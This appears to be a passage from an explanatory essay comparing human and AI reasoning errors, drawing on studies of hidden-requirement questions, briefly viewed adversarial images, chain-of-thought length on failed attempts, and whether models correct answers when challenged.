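More careful people do much better. In *The Model Says Walk*, trained volunteers judged the paired questions, in which a hidden requirement either applies or doesn't. They respected the requirement in 96.5 percent of ratings where it applied and wrongly acted on it in 9.8 percent where it didn't. Their score of 0.867 is higher than those of nine of the ten models and just below that of the best, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper calls this score optimistic because the researchers kept a question only if at least four of its five raters agreed on the answer.

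People make this error too, as well as the reverse error of seeing a requirement that isn't there. How often they do so depends heavily on how much attention they pay. The remaining difference between people and the best models is a small one of degree. Inattention is a poor explanation for the models that never said to drive, since they had to write down a reason for their answer.

### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

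Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, gave people and networks more similar conditions. They added a layer to ten image-recognition networks to blur pictures roughly as the human retina does, then altered pictures to fool those networks. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of visual noise, and asked whether each was, for example, a cat or a dog.

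People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. To check that the changes hadn't just made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it, and people made fewer mistakes than with the pattern upright. The researchers also used pictures that showed neither a cat nor a dog, such as an airplane altered so the networks would label it a dog. When people had to choose between "cat" and "dog", they picked the intended animal more often than chance. This bias was clear only in their quick answers.

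People generally weren't fooled when they had unlimited time, but the evidence for this is thinner than the rest. It is mainly the researchers' own judgement and an email survey of 13 participants. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people may be more robust because connections in the brain feed information back to earlier stages, or that people may be just as vulnerable, but to pictures that nobody knows how to make. Attackers can use a network's weights to calculate which changes will make it fail, but they have no way to do the same calculation for a brain.

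Later work disagrees about how much people and networks share. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that changes an observer might dismiss as a flaw in the image influence people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone had people choose among a network's labels for pictures that look like meaningless patterns, and people agreed with the network more often than chance. The network can only choose from those labels too, and without that restriction nobody would call a pattern of bars a crossword puzzle.

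*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* challenges this finding. It attributes much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as color. It reports that agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of pictures and labels. Picking the best of several bad labels also doesn't show that a person was fooled by the picture.

For adversarial images, part of the difference between people and networks comes from viewing time, since people err in the same direction as the networks when they see an image only briefly. These experiments don't show whether the rest of the difference is one of degree or of kind. They are also weak evidence about adversarial text. People fall for fraudulent emails, but they rarely mistake a sentence in a stranger's letter for an order from their employer.

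### Effort on attempts that fail

Reasoning models also tend to write more on problems that take people longer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) finds this even after allowing for the length of the question. People and models therefore seem to find the same problems difficult.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, shows that such a correlation can hide a difference between people and models. He reanalyzed data on people and six open reasoning models, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On puzzles that involve finding the rule behind a colored grid, people's successful attempts lasted roughly a quarter longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed chains of thought were roughly a quarter longer than their successful ones. The failed chains also contained more phrases such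 as "wait" and "actually", even at equal length.

"Disengage" describes only some of the people. Among failed human attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people gave up early while others worked hard and still failed. The results for the other two tasks are less clear:

- On questions about everyday physical and social situations, the pattern was similar, but the human difference was small enough to be chance.
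- On questions about how things relate to one another, successful attempts were longer for people and for models when Wang analyzed each group separately. A joint analysis still found a difference between them, but each model had made only five to eight errors.

Each model also attempted each problem only once, so Wang compares different models on the same problem, not repeated attempts by one model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same pattern in commercial models. GPT-5's wrong answers contained 86 percent more tokens than its right ones, and o3's contained 67 percent more. But that comparison doesn't hold the problem fixed, and harder problems would produce both longer chains of thought and more errors.

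Wang suggests that people stop when they no longer expect progress, while a model may continue longer because its training favors taking another step. He proposes testing this by giving a model the same problem many times with randomly assigned token limits. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, continuing helps on average, even though many long attempts fail. His results so far suggest that people and models differ in when they stop, most clearly on the grid puzzles, but don't show that they solve the problems differently.

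### Asked to look again

These parallels leave out how people respond to their mistakes. Someone who missed the t in "the" will usually find it when asked to look again, and someone who said to walk to the car wash will probably laugh at the mistake. On this view, a person's error is a lapse in performance, while a model that repeats its error when challenged has a more basic problem. ChatGPT did this when users argued with it about the number of b's in "blueberry".

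The reply is plausible for letters, pictures and the car wash, but the human studies above support it only indirectly, because none of them asked people to reconsider a wrong answer. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), people told that a question was important took somewhat longer than those given the ordinary instructions, and were slightly more accurate than those told it was unimportant. The reply fits the card task badly, since most people still choose the wrong cards after careful instruction.

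Models can also recover when prompted to consider the question more carefully. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car wash question in all 20 attempts with no added instructions. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, an instruction to set out the situation and the task before answering raised its success rate to 85 percent. Wu and colleagues call the errors on their impossible tasks a failure of "elicitation, not competence", which is the same distinction Firestone makes. However, the person who wrote Claude's instruction knew what the model had missed, whereas people can often find their own mistake when asked only "are you sure?"

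A fair test would ask people and models that same bare question after both right and wrong answers. If the test asked it only after wrong answers, a model that always changes its answer would look excellent. On a question with two options, that model would correct every error, but it would also replace every correct answer with a wrong one.
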